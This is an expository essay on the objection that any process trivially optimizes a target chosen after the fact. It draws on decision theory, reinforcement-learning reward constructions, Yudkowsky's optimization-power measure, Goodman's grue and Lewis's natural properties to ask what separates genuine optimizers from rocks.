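# The triviality objection: every physical process optimizes some target chosen after the fact

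## What the objection says

The triviality objection holds that any physical process, even a rock lying still, perfectly maximizes some function if someone chooses the function after seeing what the process does. If so, calling something an optimizer seems to rule nothing out, whether biologists say it of natural selection, economists of firms and markets, or computer scientists of the systems they train. The objection appears in decision theory, physics, evolutionary biology and reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical rewards), and people draw different conclusions from it.

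A rock on a hillside just lies there, whereas a chess program is a clear case of optimization. The rules of chess define a win before the game begins, the program compares moves by how well they serve that end, and it keeps winning against opponents who play quite differently. A thermostat doesn't compare options. It switches the heater on when the room falls below 20 degrees and off when the room gets warmer, yet the room ends up near 20 degrees on both cold and mild days.

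Even so, people speak of optimization in cases like the rock. The Wisconsin Institute for Discovery's *The Natural Order and Divine Law of Optimization* says that "nature optimizes", and gives the example of balls coming to rest in valleys rather than on hillsides. By that standard the rock did badly, since friction stopped it well above the valley floor. But we can always choose a standard by which it did perfectly, such as staying exactly where it is. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a rock's goal could be to roll down a hill, or to convince all observers that it is a rock. The paper also describes a broken thermostat that sets the room to 20 degrees whatever happens, and points out that we can credit it with the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, which it cannot fail to meet.

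Here, a target is the outcome, set of outcomes or ranking of outcomes that a process supposedly optimizes for. A post-hoc target is one that somebody fits to the behavior after observing it. The blog post *Optimization in physics* (2013) gives lightning, cracks and running water as examples of optimization, then concedes that one could describe practically any physical system as "optimizing the function of behaving as it does". Its author wanted criteria for what counts as optimization but offered none.

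### States, histories and utilities

Stating the objection exactly requires three terms. A state is a snapshot of a system, or of the world, at one moment. A history, which many authors call a trajectory, is a complete sequence of states and actions over time. A policy is a rule that gives the action taken after every possible history, including histories that never occur. A thermostat's policy, for example, includes what it would do at minus 40 degrees, even if the room never gets that cold. An observer normally sees one history and has to guess the policy, and a target chosen after the fact can fit either the history or the policy.

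A preference ordering ranks outcomes. In the standard treatment, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the ranking must be complete (of any two outcomes, one is at least as good as the other) and transitive (if C is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as A, then C is at least as good as A). A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. For a finite set of outcomes, some utility function reproduces the ranking if and only if the ranking is complete and transitive. Only the order of the numbers matters at this stage. A chess player who prefers a win to a draw and a draw to a loss can have the utilities 3, 2 and 1, or equally well 100, 1 and 0.

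Ranking the outcomes is not enough to choose between risky options. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a player can accept a certain draw or play on with even chances of winning and losing. If a win, a draw and a loss have utilities 3, 2 and 1, both options have an expected utility of 2. Utilities of 100, 1 and 0 rank the outcomes in the same order, but they give playing on an expected utility of 50 and the draw only 1. To measure the distances between utilities, Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed asking which gamble between the best and worst outcomes a person finds exactly as good as the middle one. If the player is indifferent between a sure draw and a gamble that wins with probability 3/4 and otherwise loses, the draw has utility 3/4 on a scale from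 0 for a loss to 1 for a win.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem generalizes this procedure. It assumes a finite set of outcomes and a preference relation over all lotteries on them, including lotteries whose prizes are further lotteries. The relation must satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that if B is at least as good as A, it remains so when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third option. The theorem states that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function on outcomes such that one lottery ranks above another exactly when its expected utility is higher. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit.

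The triviality objection depends on two things this conclusion leaves out. The theorem does not restrict what may count as an outcome or which outcomes get the high numbers. It also does not describe a mechanism, so a person whose preferences fit the axioms need not calculate anything. Some economists hold that preferences are only a record of choices. The Stanford entry notes that completeness is then automatic, because a chooser always ends up choosing something. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) goes further, arguing that an agent with any history of behavior could be coherent (its preferences could conform to axioms like these), because it could have a utility function that rates that history above every other.

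### Optimization in bits

Some claims about optimization are a good deal more exact than "nature optimizes". Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes a number. One needs a preference ordering and a measure on the space of outcomes, which in the simplest case is just a count. One then finds the share of all outcomes that rank at least as high as the outcome reached, and takes minus its logarithm to base 2:

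optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ all outcomes)

Optimization power is measured in bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of reaching the second-best of eight outcomes. Two outcomes are at least that good, so the share is 2/8 and the power is 2 bits. An outcome in the best millionth of the space scores about 20 bits.

The measure grew out of an idea about prediction, which *Optimisation Measures* illustrates with an example from Yudkowsky. A friend drives him to the airport through streets he does not know, and he can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns. The ranking of outcomes, with prompt arrival at the top, is set before the car moves. The measure also needs a baseline distribution of outcomes for comparison, such as what would happen without any optimization. Yudkowsky interprets the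 number of bits as how surprised someone would be by the result if they believed there was no optimizer, and therefore as evidence that there is one.

A commenter on his post pointed out a gap in that last step. If any optimizer nearby would have achieved at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone would do as well only once in 1,024 tries. Whether a result is evidence for an optimizer depends on how probable the result is with one compared with how probable it is without one.

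Suppose the rock could have come to rest at any of 1,024 equally likely places on the hillside. If we rank the places by height, with lower being better, and half of them are at least as low as the rock's, the rock scores 1 bit. If we instead rank its actual resting place first and tie all the others below it, the share of places at least as good is 1/1,024 and the rock scores 10 bits, the most possible with 1,024 places. Dividing the slope into about a million equally likely places raises that score to 20 bits, though the rock hasn't moved. An observer who chooses the ranking afterwards can put any resting place first, so the rock was certain to get the maximum score whether or not it was an optimizer, and the score is therefore not evidence that it was one.

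Yudkowsky raised this worry himself, asking how anyone could know that a mind did not want the random-looking string produced by 30 coin flips. He answered that attributing a want is justified only if it shortens the total description of what one observes. This idea is close to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which one treats a system as having beliefs and desires because doing so helps to predict it. The formula itself does not include this requirement and accepts any ordering the user supplies.

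### The argument premise by premise

Written out, the objection has four steps.

1. For any behavior whatever, there is some function that this behavior maximizes.
2. To optimize is to maximize some function.
3. So every system optimizes, whatever it does.
4. A predicate that is true of everything conveys nothing about any particular system.

It follows that "this system optimizes" conveys nothing about the system.

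Premise 1 has a one-line proof using an indicator utility function, which assigns 1 to what the system actually does and 0 to everything else. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this proof to every object in the universe. For a complicated behavior, the resulting target is usually gerrymandered, meaning that its members have nothing in common except that they make the claim true. Philosophers know this trick from "grue", an artificial color word that Nelson Goodman invented to challenge theories of induction.

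The objection depends mostly on premise 2. The premise is harmless in applied mathematics because the function comes with the problem. An engineer who minimizes the cost of a bridge knows what counts as cost before looking for the minimum. But when somebody says that evolution optimizes, there may be no function given in advance, and premise 2 allows anyone to supply one afterwards. An early exchange in the comments on *If it looks like utility maximizer and quacks like utility*, also on LessWrong, raises this problem. One reader asked whether all possible behavior could be described as maximizing some function under some constraints. Another agreed, and concluded that one must either specify the function beforehand or have criteria for deciding which functions are worth matching.

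As worded above, premise 4 is too strong. Conservation of energy holds for every physical system, yet it rules out perpetual motion machines. The objector should instead say that a predicate conveys nothing about a system's behavior if it would be true of the system however it behaved. Premise 1 supports the charge that "optimizes" is such a predicate, because the indicator construction works for any behavior, even behavior that would break the laws of physics.

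As long as the target can be chosen freely, we can pick one that the rock optimizes to the highest degree. So it does not help much to reply that optimization comes in degrees, with everything optimizing a little and chess programs optimizing a lot.

### A fact, a charge and a weaker thesis

People who bring up the rock may be making any of several claims. Few people dispute the mathematical fact in premise 1, but it holds only if any function is allowed and outcomes are described finely enough to distinguish the actual behavior from its alternatives.

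The charge that the concept of optimization is empty goes much further, since it also needs premises 2 and 4. The fact alone does not favor the charge, and one well-known argument uses it to support an opposing conclusion. In the LessWrong *Comment*'s reconstruction, the AI researcher Rohin Shah starts from premise 1, the claim that any behavior maximizes some utility function. He adds that not all behavior is goal-directed, where goal-directed behavior brings about some result in a sense that is true of some systems and false of others. He concludes that maximizing some utility function does not make behavior goal-directed. He takes the difference between chess programs and rocks as given and rejects the counterpart of premise 2. The choice between the two arguments depends on whether one is more confident in the definition or in the difference. The difference seems more certain, because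 people could tell a chess program from a rock long before anybody proposed to define optimizing as maximizing some function, and a definition that loses the distinction is probably a bad one.

Another thesis is that optimization is relative to a chosen target. Abel and colleagues defend a version of it for agency, by which they mean a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. They adopt an account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behavior to that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each of these conditions depends on a prior commitment, and they call the four commitments a reference frame. They cite the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the useful question is what it is adaptive to. They also hold that whether a system is meaningfully goal-directed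 depends on a reference point "whose choice is arbitrary".

The word "arbitrary" matters because a concept can be relative to a frame, as speed is, without being empty. The relativity thesis amounts to the charge of emptiness only if no frame is better than any other, and the paper does not show that. It describes its own argument as informal and leaves open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, though it names predictive power as one candidate. If predictive power does favor some frames, the choice is not arbitrary. A system may also admit several readings without admitting every reading. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) describes a theorist who asks whether the actions of an animal or a robot are consistent with trying to achieve some particular goal. More than one goal may fit, and the theorist wants to find them all.

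### Where the replies attack

Most replies grant premise 1 and deny premise 2. They define optimizing as maximizing some function and also meeting a further condition. In one family of replies, the target must meet some restriction, for instance that it is simple or that somebody named it in advance. In a second, the system must reach the target from many starting points and despite disturbances. In a third, assuming the target must help predict the system. The *Comment* belongs to this third family, as does *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which treats a variable as goal-directed toward a given utility function to the extent that assuming it optimizes that function predicts its behavior well. In a fourth, historical family, the process that shaped the system, such as natural selection or training, determines the target.

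Each added condition changes premise 1 to the claim that every behavior maximizes some function that meets the condition. If this new premise is true, the objection still applies. To answer the objection, the condition must make the new premise false, and it must be one that the chess program can meet and the rock cannot.

Other replies challenge premise 1 by limiting what the function may depend on. Decision theorists can treat two outcomes as the same when they differ only in a detail that gives no reason to prefer one to the other. In reinforcement learning, the reward often depends only on the current state and action. Under restrictions like these, there can be behaviors that no permitted function ranks above all the alternatives.

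Premise 4 also has opponents. A physicist can accept that every mechanical system obeys an extremal principle and still insist that the principle excludes most conceivable motions. The relativist can accept the argument for the bare verb "optimizes" but reply that a serious claim must include a target. "The thermostat optimizes" may well be empty, but "the thermostat keeps this room within a degree of 20" can be false, and probably is if the window is open in January.

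## How to build a utility function that makes any behavior optimal

We can prove that any behavior maximizes some function by constructing that function. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) gives the examples of a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter "A". Neither seems to have a goal, but each perfectly maximizes a function that we can write in one line.

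### Rewarding a single history

Write h* for the history that actually occurs. The history indicator is

U(h) = 1 if h = h*, and U(h) = 0 for every other history.

No history scores above 1 and h* scores 1, so the robot maximizes U. The proof doesn't depend on what h* contains, so it applies equally to a rock.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms allow this utility function. An agent with this function prefers whichever lottery gives h* the higher probability, and these preferences satisfy all four axioms.

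The *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* applies the history indicator to the twitching robot and distinguishes it from the goal of twitching for as long as possible. A robot with that goal would be a different machine, and a dangerous one. Suppose somebody unplugs the twitching robot, which could have rolled away but didn't. The robot has failed to maximize its total twitching, but it has maximized the history indicator, because getting unplugged is part of h*.

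When chance plays a part, the expected utility of a policy π under the history indicator is just the probability that the policy leads to h*:

EU(π) = P(h* | π)

This probability is the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions along h* and the probabilities of the world's responses. The policy controls only the agent's actions, so it reaches the maximum if it is certain to take the actions in h* whenever it gets the opportunity. Its behavior outside h* makes no difference. For example, if a room never gets down to minus 40 degrees, a thermostat that would catch fire at that temperature scores the same as one that would keep working.

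### Rewarding a whole policy

Shah assumes that we know the agent's entire policy. His function assigns utility to each action in the light of the history before it:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise.

The function gives 1 to whatever action the policy would take and 0 to any other, so the actual policy earns 1 at every step. For the agent that likes the letter "A", actions whose names start with "A" earn 1 and the rest earn 0. For the thermostat, the function also specifies which action earns 1 at minus 40 degrees. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines an optimal policy as one that attains the highest possible value after every history, including histories the policy would not bring about itself. Under this definition, two thermostats that differ only in extreme cold no longer tie, because only one of them does what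 the function rewards at those temperatures.

A policy can fail to maximize its own indicator when a history can end early. Suppose the robot's policy takes it over the edge of a staircase on the third step, which destroys it. Its total reward is 3. A robot that stops at the edge loses the third reward but survives, and from then on it can do whatever the policy prescribes for a robot still standing there. After six steps its total is 5, which is more than the policy achieved. The problem goes away if every history continues forever, or if one departure from the policy forfeits all later rewards.

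Another repair is to penalize departures from the policy instead of rewarding compliance. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that any policy is optimal for some reward function, using a reward of 0 for every action the policy sometimes takes in the current state and −1 for every other action. (The proof covers policies that depend only on the current state, so the reward doesn't need to depend on the history.) The robot that stops at the edge of the stairs earns −1, while the actual policy earns 0 in total. No policy can earn more than 0, however long it runs.

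Shah says that his construction had appeared before, in Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018). *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* uses it for a constructive purpose. The paper proposes learning a reward function from a user's feedback and then training a system to maximize it. It gives a "simple existence proof" that some reward function can produce the behavior the user intends. Let H be the set of histories in which the system behaves as intended. If H is not empty, reward the system every few steps if and only if its history belongs to H. Any optimal policy will then produce behavior from H with probability 1.

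If H contains only h*, this function is the history indicator with the utility spread over time. It also handles the staircase, since a robot that leaves H once gets no utility afterwards. But the user can describe H before anyone builds the system, and the histories in H share the property that the user would approve of them. We can write down Shah's function for the twitching robot only if we already know how the robot behaves.

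### Constant utility and zero reward

An even simpler construction doesn't require us to observe the system at all. It assigns every history h the same utility, U(h) = c, where c is any number. No history is better than any other, so whatever the robot does is optimal.

This function causes practical problems in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain observed behavior. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterizes the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes the function that gives zero reward everywhere. Abel and colleagues credit this result to Ng and Russell and to Russell's earlier *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an expert's actions may be optimal for many reward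 functions, some of which are "just silly".

According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of notes on a paper by Ng and Russell, the two suggested easing the problem by requiring more of the observed policy than optimality. The natural requirement is that it do better than every other policy. Zero reward fails this test because all policies tie under it.

However, this demand does not remove the triviality objection. If a policy never randomizes, a reward of 0 for its own actions and −1 for all others makes it strictly better than any policy that acts differently in a state the original policy reaches. The twitching robot therefore meets the demand, and it still does if we shrink the penalty from 1 to a millionth. Rewards as close to zero as we like can still single out twitching as the best behavior.

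Researchers therefore need another principle for choosing a reward. Ng and Russell treated the choice as an optimization problem, and Abel and colleagues mention later work that prefers simple rewards or uses the principle of maximum entropy. These principles may be sensible, but they do not come from the behavior alone, since the behavior fits the silly rewards just as well.

### Strange beliefs instead of strange wants

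So far we have adjusted the utilities to fit the behavior. We can also leave the utilities alone and adjust the beliefs.

Suppose a man wants only money, and we wrote this down before meeting him. We then watch him burn ten $10 bills. We can make this optimal by choosing a suitable prior, meaning the probabilities he assigned to the possible states of the world before he observed anything. Suppose he was almost certain that if he ever failed to burn the next bill, he would immediately lose his savings of $100,000. Burning a bill costs him $10, while keeping it would cost him nearly $100,000 in expectation, so he burns it.

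Experience doesn't correct the man's belief, because he always burns the next bill and so never finds out what would happen if he didn't. Everything he observes is what his belief led him to expect. If he stops after the tenth bill and nothing bad happens, we can choose a prior in which the threat covered only ten bills. The same trick works for any finite run of actions, provided that the man has more to lose than the actions take from him. We could even explain why the rock on the hillside stays put by assigning it a desire to be in the valley and a belief that any movement would take it uphill.

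Naming the target in advance is therefore a weak answer to the objection, because it excludes very little if we can still choose the beliefs afterwards. Allowing only reasonable priors would probably rule out the man's belief about his savings, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable prior. Without one, we have only moved the freedom to fit any behavior from the utilities to the beliefs.

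### Ties and coin flips

A behavior is weakly optimal if no alternative does better, and uniquely optimal if every alternative does worse. The constant function makes every behavior weakly optimal, but if there is more than one behavior, none is uniquely optimal. The policy indicator makes a policy that never randomizes uniquely optimal, if we judge the policy after every history and fix the problem with early endings.

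No expected-utility function can do the same for a policy that really does randomize. Suppose that the robot twitches left with probability p and right otherwise. Then

EU(mixture) = p · EU(left) + (1 − p) · EU(right).

The expected utility of flipping a coin to choose between twitching left and twitching right is an average of the expected utilities of the two actions, so it cannot exceed the larger of them. If twitching left has the higher expected utility, the robot would do better to twitch left every time. If the two are equal, a fair coin, a biased coin and always twitching left all have the same expected utility. So the fair coin can be weakly optimal, but it can never beat all the alternatives.

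*Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) proves a more general result for agents whose preferences rank probability distributions over histories and satisfy certain conditions. Each history that can occur has a set of optimal actions, and a policy is optimal if and only if it always chooses from that set, regardless of the probability it gives each action in the set.

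Giving the robot a utility of 1 for using exactly fair odds would assign utility to its policy rather than to anything that happens, since a twitch to the left looks the same whether the coin was fair or biased. It would also break the independence axiom. By that axiom, a robot that is indifferent between left and right must also be indifferent between an even mixture of left and right and an even mixture of right and right. The second mixture is the same as always twitching right, so the robot cannot strictly prefer the coin flip.

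This limit on the constructions is easy to get around. Another of Shah's examples is an agent with a randomly generated policy that assigns one action to every possible history. The agent may look erratic, but it always does the same thing after a given history, so the policy indicator fits it perfectly. We can treat the coin-flipping robot similarly by including the result of the flip in the history. Its policy is then deterministic, because it always twitches left after heads and right after tails.

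### Eight sequences and three bits

A small example shows how much optimization we can credit to a process by choosing its target afterward. A robot twitches left (L) or right (R) at each of three steps, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sequences. In the baseline, each step is a fair coin flip, so all eight sequences are equally likely.

We watch the robot produce LRR, then write a utility function that gives 1 to LRR and 0 to the other seven outcomes. The robot reached the best of eight outcomes, so it scores −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. If it had produced RLR, we would have written a different function, and the robot would still have scored 3 bits.

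Now suppose we name the target before the robot moves. It might be the single sequence LLL, or a ranking that prefers more twitches to the left. The table gives the scores in bits.

| Sequence | Indicator written afterwards | LLL, named beforehand | More Ls are better, named beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLL | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| LLR, LRL or RLL | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| LRR, RLR or RRL | 3 | 0 | 0.19 |
| RRR | 3 | 0 | 0 |

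If we name LLL beforehand, a coin-flipping robot hits it one time in eight, while a machine that reliably aims at LLL hits it every time. A hit is therefore eight times as likely from such a machine. If we started with odds of 100 to 1 against the robot being such a machine, a hit lowers them to 12.5 to 1, and a miss rules that out. With the post-hoc indicator, the machine and the coin-flipper both score 3 bits every time, so the odds stay at 100 to 1 and the score is no more informative than the rock's 10 bits.

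There are intermediate cases too. Suppose that we write down four different sequences beforehand and announce a success if the robot produces any of them. Luck alone succeeds half the time, so a success is worth 1 bit and not 3. In general, if we allow ourselves k of the eight sequences as targets, luck succeeds with probability k/8, and a success is worth

log₂(8/k) = 3 − log₂ k bits.

Reaching the target counts as 3 bits of optimization if only one of the eight sequences is a target, and 0 bits if all eight are. Someone who writes the indicator function after seeing the sequence is in effect using all eight, since they would have accepted any of them. The 3 bits of apparent optimization come entirely from the observer's choice of one sequence out of eight, which takes 3 bits to specify.

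### Does an optimization claim assert only that a function exists?

The constructions prove that every behavior maximizes some function, at least weakly. Results of this kind are common in mathematics and usually harmless. For example, any ten points at different horizontal positions lie on the graph of some polynomial of degree nine or less. A physicist still conveys information when she says that the height of a falling stone is a quadratic function of time, because most sets of ten points do not lie on a quadratic curve and an eleventh measurement could prove her wrong.

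Leike and colleagues also recognize the limits of their existence proof. After showing that a suitable reward function exists, they ask whether their reward model could represent it, whether a reasonable amount of data would be enough to learn it, whether what the model learns would generalize correctly, and whether the trained system would behave closely enough to what the user intends. They treat these as open research problems that the proof does not solve.

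The constructions don't settle whether people who say that something optimizes mean only that a suitable utility function exists. If they do, then the twitching robot optimizes, and so does every rock. But someone who says that a chess program optimizes probably means that it tends to win, which we can check by playing against it.

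## Gerrymandered targets and Goodman's grue

The twitching robot's target was whatever the robot did, and hardly anybody would accept that as a goal. A natural reply to the triviality objection is to admit only sensible targets, but then we have to say what makes a target sensible. Philosophers ran into the same difficulty when they asked which generalizations we can draw from experience.

### Green and grue emeralds

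In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman defined "grue" so that it applies to a thing examined before a certain time t if the thing is green, and to any other thing if it is blue. Let t be midnight at the start of 2030. Every emerald examined so far is green, and because it was examined before 2030, it is also grue. These emeralds seem to be as good a reason to think that all emeralds are grue as to think that all emeralds are green. But an emerald first examined in 2031 would be blue if all emeralds are grue, and green if all emeralds are green.

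An object doesn't have to change color to be grue. An emerald that somebody examined in 2025 can stay green forever and still be grue, because the date of the examination is fixed.

Philosophers had long known that the future might not resemble the past. Goodman's riddle arises even for someone who is sure that it will, since emeralds can carry on as before by continuing to be green or by continuing to be grue. Write E for the evidence so far. Both hypotheses predicted E with certainty, so by Bayes' theorem

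P(all green | E) ÷ P(all grue | E) = P(all green) ÷ P(all grue).

No matter how many emeralds we examine before 2030, the ratio of our confidence that emeralds are green to our confidence that they are grue doesn't change. So someone who is now more confident that emeralds are green must have been more confident of it before seeing any emeralds.

### A thermostat with a date in its target

We can build a target for a thermostat in the same way. The steady target is to keep the room at 20 degrees. The dated target is to keep it at 20 degrees until t and at 5 degrees from then on. If T is the temperature in a given hour, we can score a history by adding up the errors:

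steady: U = −(sum of |T − 20| over all hours)

dated: U = −(sum of |T − 20| over hours before t) − (sum of |T − 5| over hours from t on)

The two functions agree on every hour before t. A thermostat that has been one degree off for 100 hours has lost 100 points on both, and an open window in January lowers both scores by the same amount. So no record of its behavior before t, however long, can be evidence for one target over the other.

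Looking inside the thermostat would help. If it contains a metal strip that bends with heat, and no clock, it will keep holding the room at 20 degrees after t and so fail the dated target. But knowing the whole policy creates a different problem. If the thermostat would catch fire at minus 40 degrees, then "20 degrees, except in extreme cold, and then a fire" fits its policy better than "20 degrees" does. We would call the fire a malfunction, so we prefer the target that fits worse, and something other than fit must justify that preference.

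### Which targets to admit

Goodman's own solution to the riddle was entrenchment. A predicate is entrenched to the extent that people have used it, or other words for the same things, to generalize from cases they had examined to cases they had not. When two conflicting hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, we should prefer the one with the better entrenched predicates. People have often generalized about green things and almost never about grue things, so we should prefer the hypothesis about green. For the same reason, we should prefer the steady target to the dated one.

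Entrenchment gives the right result here, but it is a fact about people's habits. Bacteria swam toward sugar long before anybody had a word for it. If bacteria pursue a target, they were already pursuing it then, and biologists don't make that claim any truer by repeating it.

W. V. Quine, in *Natural Kinds* (1969), appealed to similarity. Two green emeralds are more similar than two grue emeralds would be if only one of them were green. Likewise, two evenings at 20 degrees are more alike than one at 20 and one at 5. On Quine's view, a predicate supports generalization if it is true of all and only the things of some kind. He was uneasy about this answer because he thought similarity was basic to thought and language but had a dubious standing in science. In a passage that *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reproduces, he suggests that our sense of similarity is presumably a product of natural selection,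 insofar as it fits the regularities of nature well enough for our simple predictions to succeed. Scientific theories later supply more objective standards of similarity. This gives us some reason to trust our sense of which targets are odd, at least for things like room temperatures.

David Lewis wanted a distinction that did not depend on people. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he counts any class of things as a property, however miscellaneous the class. Any two things then share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, so sharing a property does not by itself make things alike. Lewis therefore picks out a small minority of "natural" properties, which account for real resemblances and for what things can cause. In his view, physics discovers these properties. Some, such as unit electric charge, are perfectly natural, and others are less so.

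The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* contrasts pairs of properties, such as being electrically charged versus being electrically charged and not part of a fish. It also explains that Lewis later counted one imperfectly natural property as more natural than another if it had a shorter and less complex definition in terms of perfectly natural properties. By this measure, the dated thermostat target should be less natural than the steady one, because its definition needs a date and a second temperature. However, the philosopher Theodore Sider worried that everyday properties like green may only have infinitely long definitions in such terms. If green and grue both do, comparing lengths makes them equally natural, and the account fails to rank green above grue as it should. The same problem could arise for the thermostat targets if room temperature also has only infinitely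 long definitions.

### Lewis on perverse beliefs and desires

Lewis had another reason to want natural properties. He argued that we can never determine what somebody believes and wants just by finding beliefs and desires that fit their behavior, even if we know everything they would do in response to any possible evidence.

In his simplified picture, an interpretation consists of two functions. C assigns a probability to each possible world, a complete way everything might be, before any evidence comes in. V assigns each world a value. The interpretation fits if, whatever evidence the person receives, they would choose an action with at least as high an expected value as any alternative, using the probabilities obtained by updating C on that evidence. Two worlds are equivalent if the person receives the same evidence and behaves the same way in both. Fit depends only on each group of equivalent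 worlds' total probability and probability-weighted average value. We can therefore swap the probabilities and values of two equivalent worlds without affecting the fit.

Suppose that a woman sends money every year to a hospital abroad and will never find out what happens to it. On the reasonable interpretation, she is 90 percent confident that her gifts cure patients, which she values at 10, and gives a 10 percent chance to their somehow harming patients, which she values at −10. The expected value of giving is

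0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8.

If keeping the money is worth 0 to her, she gives. She also gives if the two worlds are exchanged. In that case she is 90 percent confident that her gifts harm patients, which she values at 10, and 10 percent confident that they cure patients, which she values at −10, so the expected value is again 8. This second interpretation makes her a sadist with a false belief about hospitals, and it fits her behavior exactly as well as the first.

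To explain the man who burned his $10 bills, we had to tailor a belief to ten particular actions. Lewis's exchange preserves the fit for the whole policy, so watching the woman for longer or testing her in new situations would not help unless it gave her evidence that distinguished the two worlds. Even then, she still could not tell some other worlds apart. Lewis called his simplifications "dire", since they leave out changes in basic values and limits on logical ability, among other things. He conjectured that the result would hold without these simplifications, but he did not prove it.

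Since people have fairly definite beliefs and desires, he concluded that something besides fit must help determine them. Part of his answer is a principle of charity. We should attribute to a person attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who has lived that person's life, and these attitudes have fairly natural contents. For example, we should take a person to want a long life, rather than to want a long life unless born on a Monday and, if born on a Monday, a life lasting an even number of weeks. For a woman born on a Tuesday, the same life would satisfy both desires.

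The presumption can be overturned. Saul Kripke invented "quus", an operation that agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. A pupil who has only added numbers smaller than 57 has behaved exactly as if following the rule for quus. Lewis says that the pupil intends to add, because addition is the default interpretation and nothing in the pupil's thinking favors quus. Someone could still follow the rule for quus from tomorrow, but only by specifically deciding to. Similarly, if the thermostat has no clock, its target is the steady one. If we find a timer inside that will turn the setting down to 5 degrees at t, we have a positive reason to attribute the dated target.

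Only part of this solution carries over from people to other systems. We have some idea of what a person who has lived a certain life could reasonably want, but no such idea for a market or a metal strip. For these systems, we have to apply the preference for natural targets without the rest of the principle of charity.

### Simple in which language?

Restricting the shape of targets faces a difficulty that Goodman pointed out. Let "bleen" apply to things examined before t if they are blue, and to other things if they are green. In English, the definitions of "grue" and "bleen" mention a date. But people who grew up with those two words would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", so green would seem contrived to them.

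The dated target becomes constant if we change the temperature scale. Let a reading in degrees Q equal the Celsius reading before t, and the Celsius reading plus 15 from then on. A room that drops from 20 to 5 degrees Celsius at t stays at 20 degrees Q, while a room that stays at 20 degrees Celsius rises to 35 degrees Q. Someone who thinks in degrees Q can therefore accuse us of gerrymandering when we pick a constant Celsius target.

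Lewis shows that any theory, however complicated, can be stated in three words. If we introduce a predicate F that applies to all and only the things in worlds where the theory is true, the theory becomes "everything is F". Similarly, if we introduce one word for the twitching robot's exact history, its target becomes as short as "win". A measure of simplicity that counts symbols or the length of a computer program thus depends on the language we use. To avoid this problem for theories, Lewis requires their basic vocabulary to refer only to perfectly natural properties.

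In practice, we can usually choose between the two scales by looking at how they relate to the rest of the world. A column of mercury can show a steady temperature in Celsius without a clock, but a gauge that shows degrees Q needs one. To remove this difference, a defender of Q would have to redefine the length of the column, then the workings of the clock, and so on through physics. If every quantity were redefined to match, the two descriptions would be symmetrical, and we could prefer one only by holding that some properties are in fact privileged.

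Philosophers disagree about whether any properties are privileged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of naturalness hold that green would be more natural than grue even if intelligent life had never existed. Some critics reply that people are projecting their own concerns and purposes onto the world. Others want to keep much of Lewis's philosophy without relying on privileged properties. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* proposes ways to modify his accounts, including his account of reference, so that they don't depend on such properties.

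The triviality objection fails even if no properties are privileged. In that case, a target is gerrymandered only relative to our language, and an optimization claim is relative to a vocabulary, but the claim can still be false. For example, people who have agreed to use Celsius can check on January 1, 2030 whether the room is at 20 degrees or at 5.

### Real goals with odd shapes

Allowing only natural targets risks excluding goals that people really have. Checkmate, for example, is hard to define in physical terms. Wooden pieces, plastic pieces and patterns on a screen can all be in checkmate, in an enormous number of arrangements that share no distinctive mass, charge or temperature. The rock's target of staying at rest relative to the hill is much easier to define. A strict rule that admitted only targets close to fundamental physics would therefore wrongly favor the rock over the chess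 program.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives being a cappuccino as an example of a less natural property, in contrast to being composed entirely of carbon dioxide molecules, but many people want cappuccinos. Even the dated thermostat target could be a sensible plan. A family leaving for a long holiday on January 1 might want the house comfortable until then and just warm enough afterwards to keep the pipes from freezing. A neighbor who didn't know about the holiday or the pipes would see two unrelated temperatures and an arbitrary date.

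Lewis allows for such cases by making naturalness a matter of degree and letting it trade off against fit. That seems right, but it means an odd shape counts against a target without excluding it. Some odd-looking targets are also not gerrymandered. All checkmates satisfy the rules of chess, whoever wins, and the family's two temperatures serve the same plan. The members of the twitching robot's target, however, have only the robot's behavior in common.

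### Timing and shape

A target can be faulty because somebody chose it after the fact or because it is gerrymandered. The indicator function usually has both faults. Goodman's grue has only the second, since somebody who says today that all emeralds are grue is making a risky prediction about 2030. The dated thermostat target can likewise be refuted, if the room is still at 20 degrees after t. An observer who then moves t to 2031 is also choosing the target after the fact.

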